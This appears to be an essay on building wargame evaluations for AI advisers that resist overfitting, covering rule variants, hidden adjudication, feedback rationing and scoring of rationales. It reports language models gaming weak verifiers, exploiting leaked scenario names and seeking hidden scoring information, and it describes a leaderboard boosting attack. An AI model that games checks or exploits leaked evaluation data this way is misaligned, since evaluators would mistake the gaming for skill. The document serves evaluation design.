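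Some variants only restate the problem, for example by renaming the units, rotating the map, swapping the two sides' colours or reordering the options. Good advice should stay the same once the names are translated. Other variants change an assumption, and good advice should then change in a direction the designer wrote down beforehand. For example, if the fight moves from open ground into a town, the adviser should recommend the split less often.

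The designer needs separate pass marks for runs that only restate the rules and runs that change an assumption, because a single pooled score would hide two faults. An adviser that never changes its advice gets full marks on restatements, and one that changes its advice at random can look responsive when an assumption changes.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains, some of which go east and some west. The model had to state a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A simple checker that only compares the answer with the listed trains also accepts an answer that only names each eastbound train. The researchers therefore checked every answer again on a restated copy of the puzzle, in which the trains and cars had new names. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list of the old names fails.

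On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 gave four answers that passed the first check but failed the second. GPT-5 mini gave 83 at its highest reasoning effort and none at its lowest. GPT-5 nano gave 368, and the older GPT-4 models gave none. Some of these answers hid the list inside something that looked like a rule.

Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. To test this, they trained two copies of a small model, one rewarded by the simple checker and the other by the renamed check. In the first copy, a gap between the two scores opened about halfway through training and grew to 3.5 points out of 10, while in the second it stayed near zero. This is good evidence that a weak checker can teach the habit, at least on one kind of puzzle and in one small model. It doesn't follow that such training always does so, since two of the three Olmo models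 in the comparison had gone through it and gave no such answers.

A wargame designer can use restatements of a game, such as a copy with the units renamed, in three ways. First, if the adviser submits a standing order, such as "attack whichever half of Red is weaker", the designer can replay it word for word in the renamed game. Second, if the plan names particular units, the designer can translate the names and replay it. In both cases, a change in the score that persists over repeated runs points to the adjudicator, which might be a program that processes units in list order or a language model whose rulings depend on names. Third, the designer can give the adviser the renamed game and ask for a new plan. Language models often answer the same question differently twice, so the designer first has to ask several times about the unchanged game to see how much the advice normally varies.

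Recent tests suggest that current models cope fairly well with new names. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9 and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit on a 3 × 3 grid whose lines all add up to 15, so the two games are equivalent. In a harder version, they added 5 to every number. GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88.0% in plain tic-tac-toe to 78.5%, and that of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, from 90.1% to 77.9%. Four other models did at least as well as before.

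The choice of new names matters. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports that, across 35 games, models did slightly worse at working out positions several steps ahead when the game's terms were replaced. Dictionary words did the most harm, probably because their usual meanings clashed with the rules, and random strings did the least. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, meaningful names gave models no reliable advantage over nonsense syllables, but the rules deliberately had no link to the real world. In a wargame, a good adviser should use what it knows about a real tank from its name. A designer who replaces that name with a code has to supply the tank's range, armour and speed, or the variant does more than restate the original game.

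Changing the format can lower a model's score more than changing the names. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on grid puzzles with hidden rules, using a score on which 100 means solving the first five levels about as efficiently as people did. When they replaced a labelled text board with a raw grid of 64 × 64 cells, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 22.8 to 11.0, while Claude Opus 5 fell only from 30.6 to 30.3. A designer who switches from a written briefing to raw map coordinates may therefore be testing how well the adviser reads maps.

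Unfamiliarity has a similar effect even when the rules stay fixed. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models 500 well-known chess positions, 500 reached by random legal moves and 500 with pieces scattered on random squares. The less familiar the positions, the worse the models played and the more often they proposed illegal moves. Most of the models used little or no reasoning, so the drop may be smaller for a current model given time to think. An auditor should still not treat every drop on a strange variant as proof of an exploit. The simple reference plan can show whether the variant is harder, but not whether the adviser's drop comes from overfitting or from unfamiliarity.

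### Objectives and deadlines in two sets of crisis games

Two 2026 studies changed the aims or time limits of a nuclear crisis game between AI models. The models played national leaders rather than advisers, so the findings apply to advisers only by analogy.

League and Dawson ran three versions of their border dispute between Red and Blue. In the first, both sides set their own aims, and the crisis ended without war after some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also had tactical nuclear weapons, but the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and this change led the players to use nuclear weapons.

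Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games among GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 moves, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games had no stated deadline, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 won all six without a deadline and two of six with one. An evaluator who used only one kind of scenario would have picked a different winner depending on which kind it was.

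These are small samples. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a contrast as large as GPT-5.2's about 6% of the time, even if every game were independent. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. Without a deadline, the players were fighting over alliances and status, while the deadline scenarios included one in which the other side was about to launch a nuclear strike and one in which defeat meant the end of the regime. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadlines from the stories, but he thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadlines the likelier cause. The game also added accidents that could push a move up the escalation ladder, and two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents.

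League and Dawson compare their result with that of Payne, who found tactical nuclear use in 95% of his games. They note that their players, unlike his, wrote moves freely instead of choosing from a menu and, in the first two cases, had no assigned goals. They suspect the difference in goals mattered, but concede that they ran each case too few times to know. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data, because writing on nuclear strategy covers threats at length and backing down very little.

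Designers can separate such causes by running every combination of the changes. If a game can give or withhold an objective, offer a menu or free text, and set a deadline or none, it has eight versions. Playing each version 20 times takes 160 games and lets designers test each factor by comparing 80 games with the other 80. If about half of all games end in nuclear use, a difference of 16 percentage points between the two sets would be about two standard errors. Designers should repeat the series with several models because, as League and Dawson point out, running one model a thousand times only measures that model's bias more precisely.

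Advice can change with the objective without being overfitted. A government that insists on its own terms runs greater risks, and an honest adviser's plan should reflect that. Before the run, the designer can state that a harder objective should bring riskier advice, and can set a limit, such as no first use of nuclear weapons over a border dispute. If advice goes past the limit, a person needs to judge whether the objective, the game or the adviser is at fault.

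### Building the set and holding part of it back

The designer starts with the log of exploits and open assumptions from testing. For each assumption, the designer writes at least two alternatives that a competent officer would defend, so that advice does not lose marks for failing in an absurd world. Five assumptions with two alternatives each give 32 combinations, which is usually too many for human players but easy for software to run.

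New rules also need testing, and Ning and colleagues describe checks that a wargame designer could copy. Two programs, written separately from the same description of a rule, had to agree on test boards. Removing the rule had to change which solutions were valid, since otherwise it had no effect. Levels that random play or simple tricks could solve were thrown out. A language model that had not seen the rules played each finished game to check that a player could work them out. The researchers rejected 5 of 42 candidate rules and 97% of candidate levels. The wargame equivalent of a level that random play can solve is a variant in which a random plan does as well as a considered one.

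The designer then decides which rules to hold back from training. If the training games use n = 2, 1.75, 1.5 and 1.25, the organisers would learn little from a test at n = 1.6, because the adviser has seen laws on both sides of it. It is better to hold back a whole family of rules, meaning all the variants that change the same part of the game. If the training games vary only the loss equation, the held-out family could vary movement, for example by letting Red's halves reunite after a few turns.

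Of the eight public test games that Ning and colleagues used, four combined rules from the training games in new ways, and four used rules that appeared nowhere in training. They kept another 17 games with new rules private. After they trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 22 games with other rules, its score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and it solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67. A smaller model gained nothing from the same training. Some general skill at working out new rules evidently carried over, but the trained Qwen model still failed over 90% of the levels.

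Other tests on altered rules are less encouraging. Ning and colleagues cite HardcoreLogic, a benchmark of unusual variants of familiar logic puzzles, on which models perform much worse. In *Baba is LLM*, van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025) tested six models on a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing blocks of text. The smaller models struggled to apply the changes, and extra training on the game helped them analyze levels but did not significantly improve their solutions. Newer models may do better. None of this work involved wargames, and whether training on varied wargames produces better advice under new rules is untested.

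The designer also has to decide how much to tell the adviser about the changed rules. In a separate test with shorter answers, Ning and colleagues found that a written statement of the rules raised Claude Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8. A general hint of the same length, which did not reveal the rules, raised it only to 63.6. Qwen3.8-27B scored 10.1 with the rules and 9.1 with the hint. A strong adviser's poor score on an unannounced variant may therefore mean only that it didn't know what had changed. An adviser should at least receive the facts that a commander would have, such as whether the fight is in a town.

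### Average, worst-case and quantile scoring

Once an adviser has a score on each variant, someone has to combine them. Suppose a share p of runs uses the square law and the rest use the linear law, and the adviser recommends the split without knowing which applies. Its mean margin is:

37.4p − 20(1 − p) = 57.4p − 20

On average, the split beats a head-on attack, which scores zero, once p exceeds about 0.35. It averages −2.8 at p = 0.3 and +3.0 at p = 0.4, so whether the advice looks good depends on the mix the designer chooses. If p is meant to represent the real problem, it has to come from a judgement about where the fight would take place. The organisers should set p before they see any scores.

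Worst-case scoring doesn't require p. It takes each plan's lowest score across the variants, which is −20 for the split and 0 for the head-on attack. But it ignores how likely each variant is. If 95% of the runs use the square law, the split averages 34.5, and worst-case scoring still ranks it below the head-on attack's draw. One badly designed variant can also decide the comparison.

Quantile scoring falls between scoring by the average and scoring by the worst case. The 10th percentile, for example, is the score that the plan falls below in a tenth of runs. Suppose 80 of 100 runs use the square law and 20 use the linear law. The split's average is 25.9 and its worst case is −20. Its 10th percentile is also −20, but its 25th percentile is 37.4, because with only two possible results the quantile jumps from one to the other. The average of the worst quarter of runs is steadier. That quarter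 contains 20 linear runs and five square ones, so its average is −8.5.

Averaging scores across variants suits a plan that a force will use many times, provided the sponsor can justify the mix of variants. If a single failure would be disastrous, the worst result should count for more, and the organisers should check that each variant is plausible enough to justify rejecting a plan that fails in it.

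An adviser trained on its worst score can become too cautious. It learns to recommend the draw everywhere, including on open ground where the split is sound. The designer can detect this by measuring regret, the gap between a plan's score and the best known plan's score in the same variant. The head-on attack has a regret of 37.4 under the square law and 0 under the linear law, while the split has a regret of 0 under the square law and 20 under the linear law. The split is therefore the better plan when judged by largest regret, although the head-on attack is better when judged by worst score.

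Caution can also be a reasonable response to missing information. An adviser that knows which law applies can split Red under the square law and attack head-on under the linear one, for an average of 37.4p. At p = 0.5 that is 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 for an adviser that has to recommend the split without knowing the law. The ten-point difference comes from information the organisers withheld, so an auditor should not count it against the adviser.

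### When the variants share a flaw or give themselves away

Payne's seven scenarios differ in their stories, stakes and deadlines, but all share the central assumption that escalating further than the opponent gains territory. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. Other rules limit this advantage without removing it, since fiercer combat wears down both sides' forces and threats to destroy cities count for less until somebody has used a nuclear weapon. Payne reads the results as support for the strategist Herman Kahn's view that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, but the territory rule builds much of that view into the game.

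However many variants share a flawed assumption, together they test it only once. One warning sign is that a simple fixed policy, such as always going one step above the opponent's last move, scores well in every variant. Designers tend to repeat their own assumptions without noticing, so someone from outside the team should write some of the variants, starting from the real problem rather than the existing rulebook.

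An adviser may also learn to recognise each variant and give the answer that suits it. Rada and Lisý examined summaries of the models' reasoning in their disguised games. Three of the smaller models named tic-tac-toe in 92% to 95% of cases when the numbers had to add up to 15, and in 26% to 54% when the researchers had added 5 to every number. These are minimum figures, since a model may recognise a game without naming it. In repeated prisoner's dilemma games, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that models noticed a change in the opponent's strategy within a few rounds, although they adapted less well than people to changes in the environment.

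Recognition is a fault only when it relies on something a real commander would not see. Dropping the split because the fight is in a town is good advice, but dropping it because the linear-law scenarios all share a template is not. To tell which the adviser is doing, the designer can write two templates and use each for half of the square-law runs and half of the linear-law runs, describing the ground correctly in all of them. If the adviser recommends the split in 90% of runs with one template and 10% with the other, whatever the ground, it is responding to the template.

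## Keeping the adjudication model from the player

Organisers can make a wargame harder to exploit by withholding its adjudication model, because an adviser that cannot read the rules has to guess what wins. This takes little effort, and armed forces already hide a good deal from human players, but each result the organisers report reveals part of the model.

### What organisers can withhold

Organisers can hide some parts of an adjudication model and disclose others. The examples in the table come from Blue's plan to split Red.

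| Part | Example | How an adviser can still learn it | What honest advice loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text | Red's halves cannot rejoin | By comparing plans that differ in one respect | The adviser may recommend moves that the game cannot represent |
| Parameters | The exponent n in the loss law is 1.75 | From margins of victory | Facts a commander would know, if the organisers hide those too |
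| Scoring formula | Blue's survivors minus Red's | By matching final positions to scores | Knowledge of what the sponsor wants |
| Reasons for rulings | "Blue had too few units left for the second fight" | From outcomes, slowly | The chance to learn from a mistake |

The adviser should know a missile's range because it is a fact about the world. Hiding the exponent n, which exists only in the game, does little harm to honest advice, provided the adviser knows the terrain.

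The scoring formula needs similar care. To give useful advice, an adviser has to know that Blue's task is to hold the town, but not how many points Blue loses for each lost unit, because that detail makes staying at home look attractive. Explanations of rulings need the most caution, because one sentence from an umpire can reveal a hidden rule.

### Closed adjudication with human players

In the large games at the US Naval War College, players and adjudicators often never meet. Players send in orders, the adjudicators argue over them in private, and the players get back a situation report. In Global 14B, according to Burns and colleagues, players submitted hundreds of orders in each move but got feedback on only 214, and each cell saw only part of the picture.

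Computer simulations hide more of the adjudication model than rigid games do. The website opanalytics.ca compares the software behind simulations such as Janus to a rigid game's rulebook, except that players generally see only the interface.

A recent game shows that organisers can keep an adjudication model from players without ever writing it down. In *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (2025), Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield of the U.S. Army War College describe Pacific Strategy, a three-day student game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The map showed students only their own forces and the enemy units they would realistically have found. Each team briefed its plan for 30 minutes and handed in a written version, usually five to ten pages long. The faculty then met to settle the major results, and a language model compared the two plans and recommended an outcome.

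In this first run, the faculty gave the model no criteria for choosing between plans. It judged them on how they balanced risk against decisiveness, how well they combined land, sea, air and other forces, and how they used allies. The faculty noticed that these criteria roughly matched the college's courses, so an attentive student could have guessed them. An adviser could also learn from a few rulings that plans with a paragraph about allies tend to do well, whether or not the paragraph would help in a war.

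These practices are meant to reproduce a commander's limited view of the battle or to save time, not to stop players from exploiting the rules. Most human players take part in too few games to work out the tables from the results, but an AI adviser may play thousands.

### How results give the rules away

Suppose a game has six rules and the organisers have chosen one of two settings for each, giving 64 possible rule sets. A win or a loss can at best halve the possibilities, so an adviser needs at least six results to identify the right one. Six are enough only if every game splits the remaining possibilities evenly and chance plays no part. If chance reverses one result in four, each result provides only about 0.19 of a bit of information, and the minimum rises to about 32 games, which is still a small number for software.

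Reporting scores reveals more about the adjudication model than reporting only who won. The split gives a different margin under each of the five loss laws from n = 2 to n = 1, so an adviser that knows these five laws are possible can identify the one in use from a single reported margin. If the organisers report only that Blue won, three of the five remain possible.

Over thousands of training games, an adviser can learn to give advice that fits a loss table it has never read, without explicitly working out the table. Organisers should therefore treat any adjudication model used in training as known to the adviser, even if they keep the document secret.

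### Reusing a held-out test

Organisers intend to keep held-out results secret, but telling a developer that version 3 failed gives them feedback they will use to change version 4. Research on data analysis and machine-learning contests, where people use the same test data many times, shows how much damage such feedback does.

Take a test of n = 100 games. In each, either splitting Red or attacking head-on is the right choice, and the organisers report only the share of right choices. Suppose a developer fixes k = 25 advisers before seeing any result. Leaving out constants, the largest error in the 25 reported shares is about √(log k / n), or 0.18. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on scoring machine-learning contests, give the full inequality:

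chance that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε ≤ 2k·e^(−2ε²n)

For 25 advisers and 100 games, it puts every error below 0.19 with 95% confidence.

Once an entry can depend on earlier results, the error can grow as √(k/n), which is 0.50 for the same numbers. Blum and Hardt's "boosting attack" produces this growth with only one adjustment. The attacker submits k lists of random answers, keeps those that scored at least half, and builds a final list by majority vote among them. A list that scored 54 out of 100 is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, likewise point out that a single round of adapting to results can make plain averages misleading.

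The constants matter in a test this small. The next table gives expected scores on the 100-game test for an attacker who knows nothing about the battles and so has a true score of 50.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60 | 61 |
| 100 | 62 | 71 |
| 400 | 65 | 86 |

With 25 lists, feedback inflates the score by only one point more than picking the best list does, so comparing 0.18 with 0.50 overstates the difference for this attack. An attacker who also reversed the lists that scored below half would score about 66. With 400 lists, the majority vote scores 86 without any knowledge of war.

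Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when an entry beats the best released score by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Suppose the margin is five points and the first adviser gets 52 right. The Ladder rounds to the nearest five and reports 50. The second adviser gets 54, which is less than five points above 50, so its developer sees 50 again and cannot tell whether the change helped a little or did harm. This gives the attack little information. The third adviser gets 58, and its developer sees 60. Each success also raises the score that the next random list must beat, which keeps the number of released scores small.

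In the worst case, the Ladder's error grows roughly as the cube root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of entries and n is the number of hidden answers. Blum and Hardt tried the boosting attack on 4,000 hidden answers. The usual scoring method, which reports every result to five decimal places, greatly overstated the score of the attacker's final entry, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance among that many random entries. But a wargame series is much smaller, and for 100 games and 25 entries the formula gives 0.32, which is a weak guarantee.

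Real developers may do less harm than the attack. Blum and Hardt recalculated the results of a Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable entries from 200 teams. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder ranked the leaders almost as Kaggle had. But Dwork and colleagues write that Kaggle contests frequently reveal significant overfitting when the organisers switch to fresh data at the end. Blum and Hardt suggest that some cases are milder because people who use the test only to check whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best are already behaving like the Ladder. That reason does not apply to software trained on every result, which uses the test for more than this check.

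### Rationing the feedback

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a bound that organisers can use to decide how much to reveal. If all the feedback so far fits into b bits, there are at most 2ᵇ possible feedback histories, and so at most 2ᵇ advisers the developer could have arrived at. The chance of a misleading final score is therefore at most 2ᵇ times the chance for one adviser fixed in advance.

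For one fixed adviser, the chance that its score on 100 independent test games overstates its true score by 25 points or more is below four in a million. Twenty-five unrestricted yes-or-no answers allow about 33.6 million possible sequences of answers, and the bound becomes useless. The developer can do better by asking only whether the test score confirms the score in the known game, and agreeing to stop after the second "no". At most 326 sequences are then possible, and the chance of a 25-point overstatement stays below about 0.13%. Dwork and colleagues' method for validating results uses the same principle, since expected answers reveal little.

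Rounding scores to the nearest five points does not guarantee protection, because Blum and Hardt's attack works in theory even if each reported score is off by 1/√n, which is ten points in a test of 100 games. Reporting only whether a score passes a fixed threshold is safer, and organisers can limit full scores and explanations to the training games.

Batching feedback also helps. In the 2014 paper, the amount of data needed grows with the number of rounds of feedback, but only slowly with the number of questions in each round. An organiser with 100 test games could divide them into four sets of 25, use a fresh set for each round, and let a developer submit several versions at once. The win rates would be less precise, since chance moves a win rate about twice as far over 25 games as over 100.

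The count has to include everything a developer enters. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If a company entered four versions as four advisers, scoring them with the same accuracy would take about four times as many games.

Organisers can also spread the feedback over several adjudicators. They might write eight adjudication models and choose one by lot for each test, without telling the developer which one. With human umpires, they would rotate the people. Scores from different models are not directly comparable, so organisers also have to run the simple reference plan through all of them. Designers at the Naval Postgraduate School typically build a new adjudication model for each game because each game has its own purpose, but this also limits what players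 can learn about the model.

The last step is to retire adjudication models. An auditor can run the same adviser under a much-used model and a new one, and measure its lead over the reference plan under each. If the lead is clearly larger under the old model, the organisers should stop using that model for tests, though they can still use it for training. They should also retire a model when someone leaks it or its feedback budget runs out.

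### When the name gives away the secret

Advisers also learn from labels, file names and anything else organisers leave accessible. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models designed drones to survive missions under hidden conditions. Each model divided protection among seven parts of the drone, tested designs on up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and submitted one design for a fleet of 1,000, with a report explaining its choice.

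Some scenarios contained a trap. In one family, a working antenna attracted the enemy, so the drones that came back tended to have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna looked sensible but made things worse. A model could discover this honestly only by running experiments.

The scenario names were meant to be hidden, but the software that passed information to the models included them. The researchers noticed because some reports were suspiciously well informed. Among the 13 affected models, the share of trials in which the final report repeated the name ranged from 20% for Grok-4.20 to 62% for GLM-5.1, and was generally higher for stronger models. One model inferred from the name alone that conditions would change between its experiments and the final mission.

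On the leaked trials, survival was 9 to 28 percentage points higher than with the name removed, with an average gain of 18.5 points. GLM-5.1 survived 94% of the time with the name and 66% without it. The researchers calculated that the best possible rate was 78% to 85%, so the name may not have been the only help these runs had, or the ceiling may not hold for every scenario. Either way, a sponsor who compared scores would have mistaken help from the name for skill.

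Chen and colleagues fixed the fault by masking the name and cutting the models off from the administrative parts of the simulator before collecting their main results. They concluded that AI agents will look for a shortcut when they get the chance, and in 2026 some agents did seek out hidden scoring information.

Counting repeated names is an imperfect measure, because a model can use a name without mentioning it, or mention it without gaining anything. It is still a simple check for leaks, and a wargame designer can build one in by giving every hidden file a unique, meaningless code. If a code appears in an adviser's report, the adviser has had access to something it should not have seen. The visible names should be meaningless too, since anyone could infer the combat rule from a scenario called "city fight, linear law".

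### The case for open rules

Practising wargamers have good reasons for wanting players to know the rules. At the 2022 Naval War College forum, Pete Pellegrino said players need to know the adjudication rules to know how to play, and that his cell tries to be transparent so that "players fight each other not adjudication". Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA, a US research organisation, recommended games in which players debate the outcomes, since everyone then hears the arguments and there is no "black box".

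Hidden rulings are also hard to contest. Pellegrino described players who pick apart the situation report, convinced that the adjudicators are incompetent, while the adjudicators think the same of the players. Sometimes players decide the game is unrealistic and stop trying. An AI adviser will not stop trying for that reason, but the officers who play out its plan may, and a sponsor may not believe a score that nobody can explain.

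Hiding the model can also let a bad ruling survive longer. CSIAC lists the referees' opinions and biases as the main weakness of free adjudication, along with the time it takes. If Downes-Martin is right that adjudicators dominate games about novel problems, secrecy protects the people with the most power over the game from criticism. The air commanders whose complaints exposed the 25% night figure in RSAS did not need to see the table, but they needed staff willing to look it up.

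Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield reached a similar view after Pacific Strategy, where questions such as how far a carrier can travel in 72 hours kept coming up. They recommended agreed parameters that everyone can see, partly to stop competitive students from "calling foul". Their recommendation supports disclosing facts about the world, but it leaves open whether to disclose the rules that decide whether a plan wins.

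Much of the disagreement is about what the game is for. In an educational game, a student learns by understanding the model and questioning it, and the final score hardly matters. Halsey Alfa gives all its teams the adjudication tables because it wants to find the best play for both sides, and playing repeatedly with known tables is a good way to do that. But when a force uses the score to choose which adviser to buy, open tables let a developer train its adviser against them. That is a reason to keep the tables secret, although none of this work compares the advice that hidden and open rules produce in the same wargame.

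Secrecy can also make a competent adviser look weak, as it did with Claude Opus 5 on Ning and colleagues' puzzles. An organiser can test for this by giving one copy of the adviser the full rules of a training game and another only the commander's facts. If the first copy scores higher in that game but not when both play a fresh variant, its extra points came from fitting the rules.

### Disclosing the rules after the series

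Organisers can get much of the benefit of both secrecy and openness by keeping the model secret during scoring and publishing it afterwards. Players have to wait for an explanation, and organisers have to accept scrutiny of their rulings.

Before the first game, the organisers write down the rules, parameters, scoring formula and judging instructions. They add a long random string to the document and publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The random string stops a developer from calculating the hash of each likely rule set and seeing which one matches. At the end, the organisers publish the full document, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the rules haven't changed.

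During the series, an independent reviewer with access to the full model hears complaints. A player who thinks a ruling is absurd writes down why, and the reviewer checks the ruling against the rules and the facts. The reviewer should tell the player only that the ruling stands or that the organisers will correct it, since a full explanation would reveal the rule. If the reviewer finds a defect, the organisers fix it, replay the affected games for every adviser and record the change.

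After the last game, the organisers release everything, including the reasons for each ruling. The Navy Warfare Development Command offers a model for explaining rulings to players. Will Startin told the forum that the command's lead adjudicator reviews rulings so that the staff can defend them, then takes players through the assumptions and source documents. For a scored series, the organisers should set a period for appeals and recalculate the ranking if one succeeds. They should also publish how the ranking would change under each disputed rule, because an adviser that wins under only one of them has a weak claim to be best.

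Once an organisation discloses its adjudication model, every developer can train on it the next day, so the next series needs new rules. Writing and testing them may cost more than running the games. An organisation that cannot afford this can let developers' representatives read the model under supervision, or publish only the disputed rulings. Either option keeps the model partly secret but leaves some complaints unanswered.

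## Scoring the adviser's reasons as well as its results

An organiser can't learn why a plan worked from its result alone. In the square-law game, Blue ends with the same 37 units whether the adviser split Red because 80 units could fire on 50 or because splitting had won earlier games. Organisers can try to tell these two advisers apart by also scoring the rationale, meaning the reasons an adviser submits with its plan.

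Downes-Martin gave wargamers grounds for scoring reasons as well as results in 2013. He blamed the unreliable results of games about novel problems, such as a regional nuclear conflict, on the dominance of adjudicators and on designers who treat the players' decisions as the main output. If nobody can reliably say what a decision would achieve, the reasoning behind it is worth more than the decision, because a reader can examine the reasoning without trusting the adjudicator's ruling.

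Most game records leave out that reasoning. A computer replay shows where units moved, but not why. In 2025 a team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a US research centre, was trying to recover some of it in a wargame that people and language models can play together. According to the laboratory's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, the software will interpret players' actions and the motives behind them. The method comes from an AI co-pilot that has to work out what a fighter pilot is trying to do. An inferred motive is only a guess, but an organiser could compare it with the adviser's own account.

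In matrix games, the reasons given for an action affect its chance of success. A player states an action, its intended effect and why it should work, and opponents say why it should fail. In one common version, the player rolls two dice and needs a total of 7 or more, adding one to the roll for each good reason and subtracting one for each good objection. With no arguments on either side, the action succeeds 58% of the time. Two unanswered reasons raise that to 83%, and two unanswered objections cut it to 28%.

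A fluent adviser can win a matrix game by arguing well. In other kinds of game, the umpire should not see the adviser's rationale, because a persuasive one might earn a favourable ruling. But organisers can still let the opponent reply, as in a matrix game, by having the Red players write a short rebuttal for whoever judges the rationale.

### Recording the reasons before play

The adviser fills in four entries before the game starts, and the organisers store them where nobody can edit them. For Blue's plan to split Red, the entries might read as follows.

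| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | Twenty units cut Red in two. On open ground, all 80 remaining units can fire at the first 50 Red units, destroy them quickly and then turn on the rest. |
| Predicted events | Blue wins the first fight (95% likely), has 55 to 70 units left after it (80%) and wins the second fight (90%). |
| Assumptions | All Blue units can fire at once and switch targets. Red's halves cannot rejoin. Twenty units are enough to split Red. |
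| What would change the advice | Buildings that leave most Blue units without a shot, or a second road that lets Red's halves meet. |

A judge then reads the entries, Red's rebuttal and the facts a commander would have. The judge should not know which adviser wrote the rationale or what the result was, because people tend to rate a decision more highly once they know it turned out well. Two judges working separately are better than one, since a single judge may not give the same mark twice.

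Judges usually work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A rubric might give 4 points for a mechanism that would work outside the game, 3 for naming the assumption most likely to fail, 2 for predictions with numbers and 1 for saying what would change the advice. An adviser with a nonsensical mechanism can still score 6 out of 10. The organisers can prevent this by giving no points unless the mechanism is sound.

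A sound rationale for the split has to state that all of Blue's units can fire at once. This is the condition for the square law, so the designer should change the loss equation next. "Concentrating force is a principle of war" is not a sound rationale, because it applies equally well to a fight in which the split loses. The designer should also test the assumption that Red's halves cannot rejoin. If they rejoin before the shooting starts, Blue's 80 units face all 100, and Red wins with √(100² − 80²) = 60 units left under the square law, compared with 20 under the linear law.

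Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the US Army War College that shows why a plan's assumptions need to be written down. In July 2025 a team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. Half an hour into play, the team realised that it was flawed, yet one member still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." A list of the resources the plan assumed would have let the team check them before the game. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

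They also report an exercise in which Army students drafted US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. None of the students' proposals mentioned Taiwan, and neither did the AI. A judge who marks only what a rationale contains would miss such an omission. Someone who knows the problem should therefore list what a good rationale ought to cover before reading any.

### Checking the predictions against the game log

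The organisers can score the adviser's predictions with the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, it adds the squared errors of the probabilities given to "yes" and "no". A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. The adviser's three predictions score well under one loss law and badly under the other.

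| Prediction | Square-law game | Linear-law game |
|---|---|---|
| Blue wins the first fight (95%) | Yes: 0.005 | Yes: 0.005 |
| Blue has 55 to 70 units left (80%) | Yes, it has 62: 0.08 | No, it has 30: 1.28 |
| Blue wins the second fight (90%) | Yes: 0.02 | No: 1.62 |
| Average | 0.035 | 0.97 |

In the linear-law game, the log also shows which step in the causal chain failed. Blue won the first fight but had 30 units left instead of at least 55, so the plan was already failing before Red's second half joined. The designer should therefore check how the game computes losses before looking at how Red played.

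An adviser that has learned the game's loss equation will predict the log better than one that understands only the real problem, so accurate predictions don't prove that an adviser's reasoning is sound. If an adviser that has never seen the rules correctly predicts 62 units after the first fight and 37 after the second, an auditor should suspect that it has worked out the equation from earlier results. Organisers should therefore use predictions mainly to find out where a plan went wrong, and give little credit for precision that no real commander could achieve.

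### Four combinations of reasons and results

Once the organisers have a judgement of the reasons and a result from the game, they can decide what to do next.

| Reasons | Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Sound advice, or a game that shares the adviser's assumptions | Change the rule that the main assumption depends on, and replay |
| Good | Bad | Bad luck, a flaw in the game or a false assumption | Replay, then compare the log with the predictions |
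| Bad | Good | An exploit, luck or a good plan that the adviser cannot explain | Test the plan as a suspected exploit before counting the win |
| Bad | Bad | Poor advice | Reject the plan, and have a second judge check a sample of such cases |

Replaying a game is an easy way to rule out bad luck. A plan that should win 70% of its games will lose three in a row only 2.7% of the time. If a well-argued plan keeps losing, the organisers may have found a defect in the game. In the RSAS simulation, for example, an adviser could have argued correctly that modern aircraft fight well at night, and its repeated losses would then have led the staff to the outdated 25% figure.

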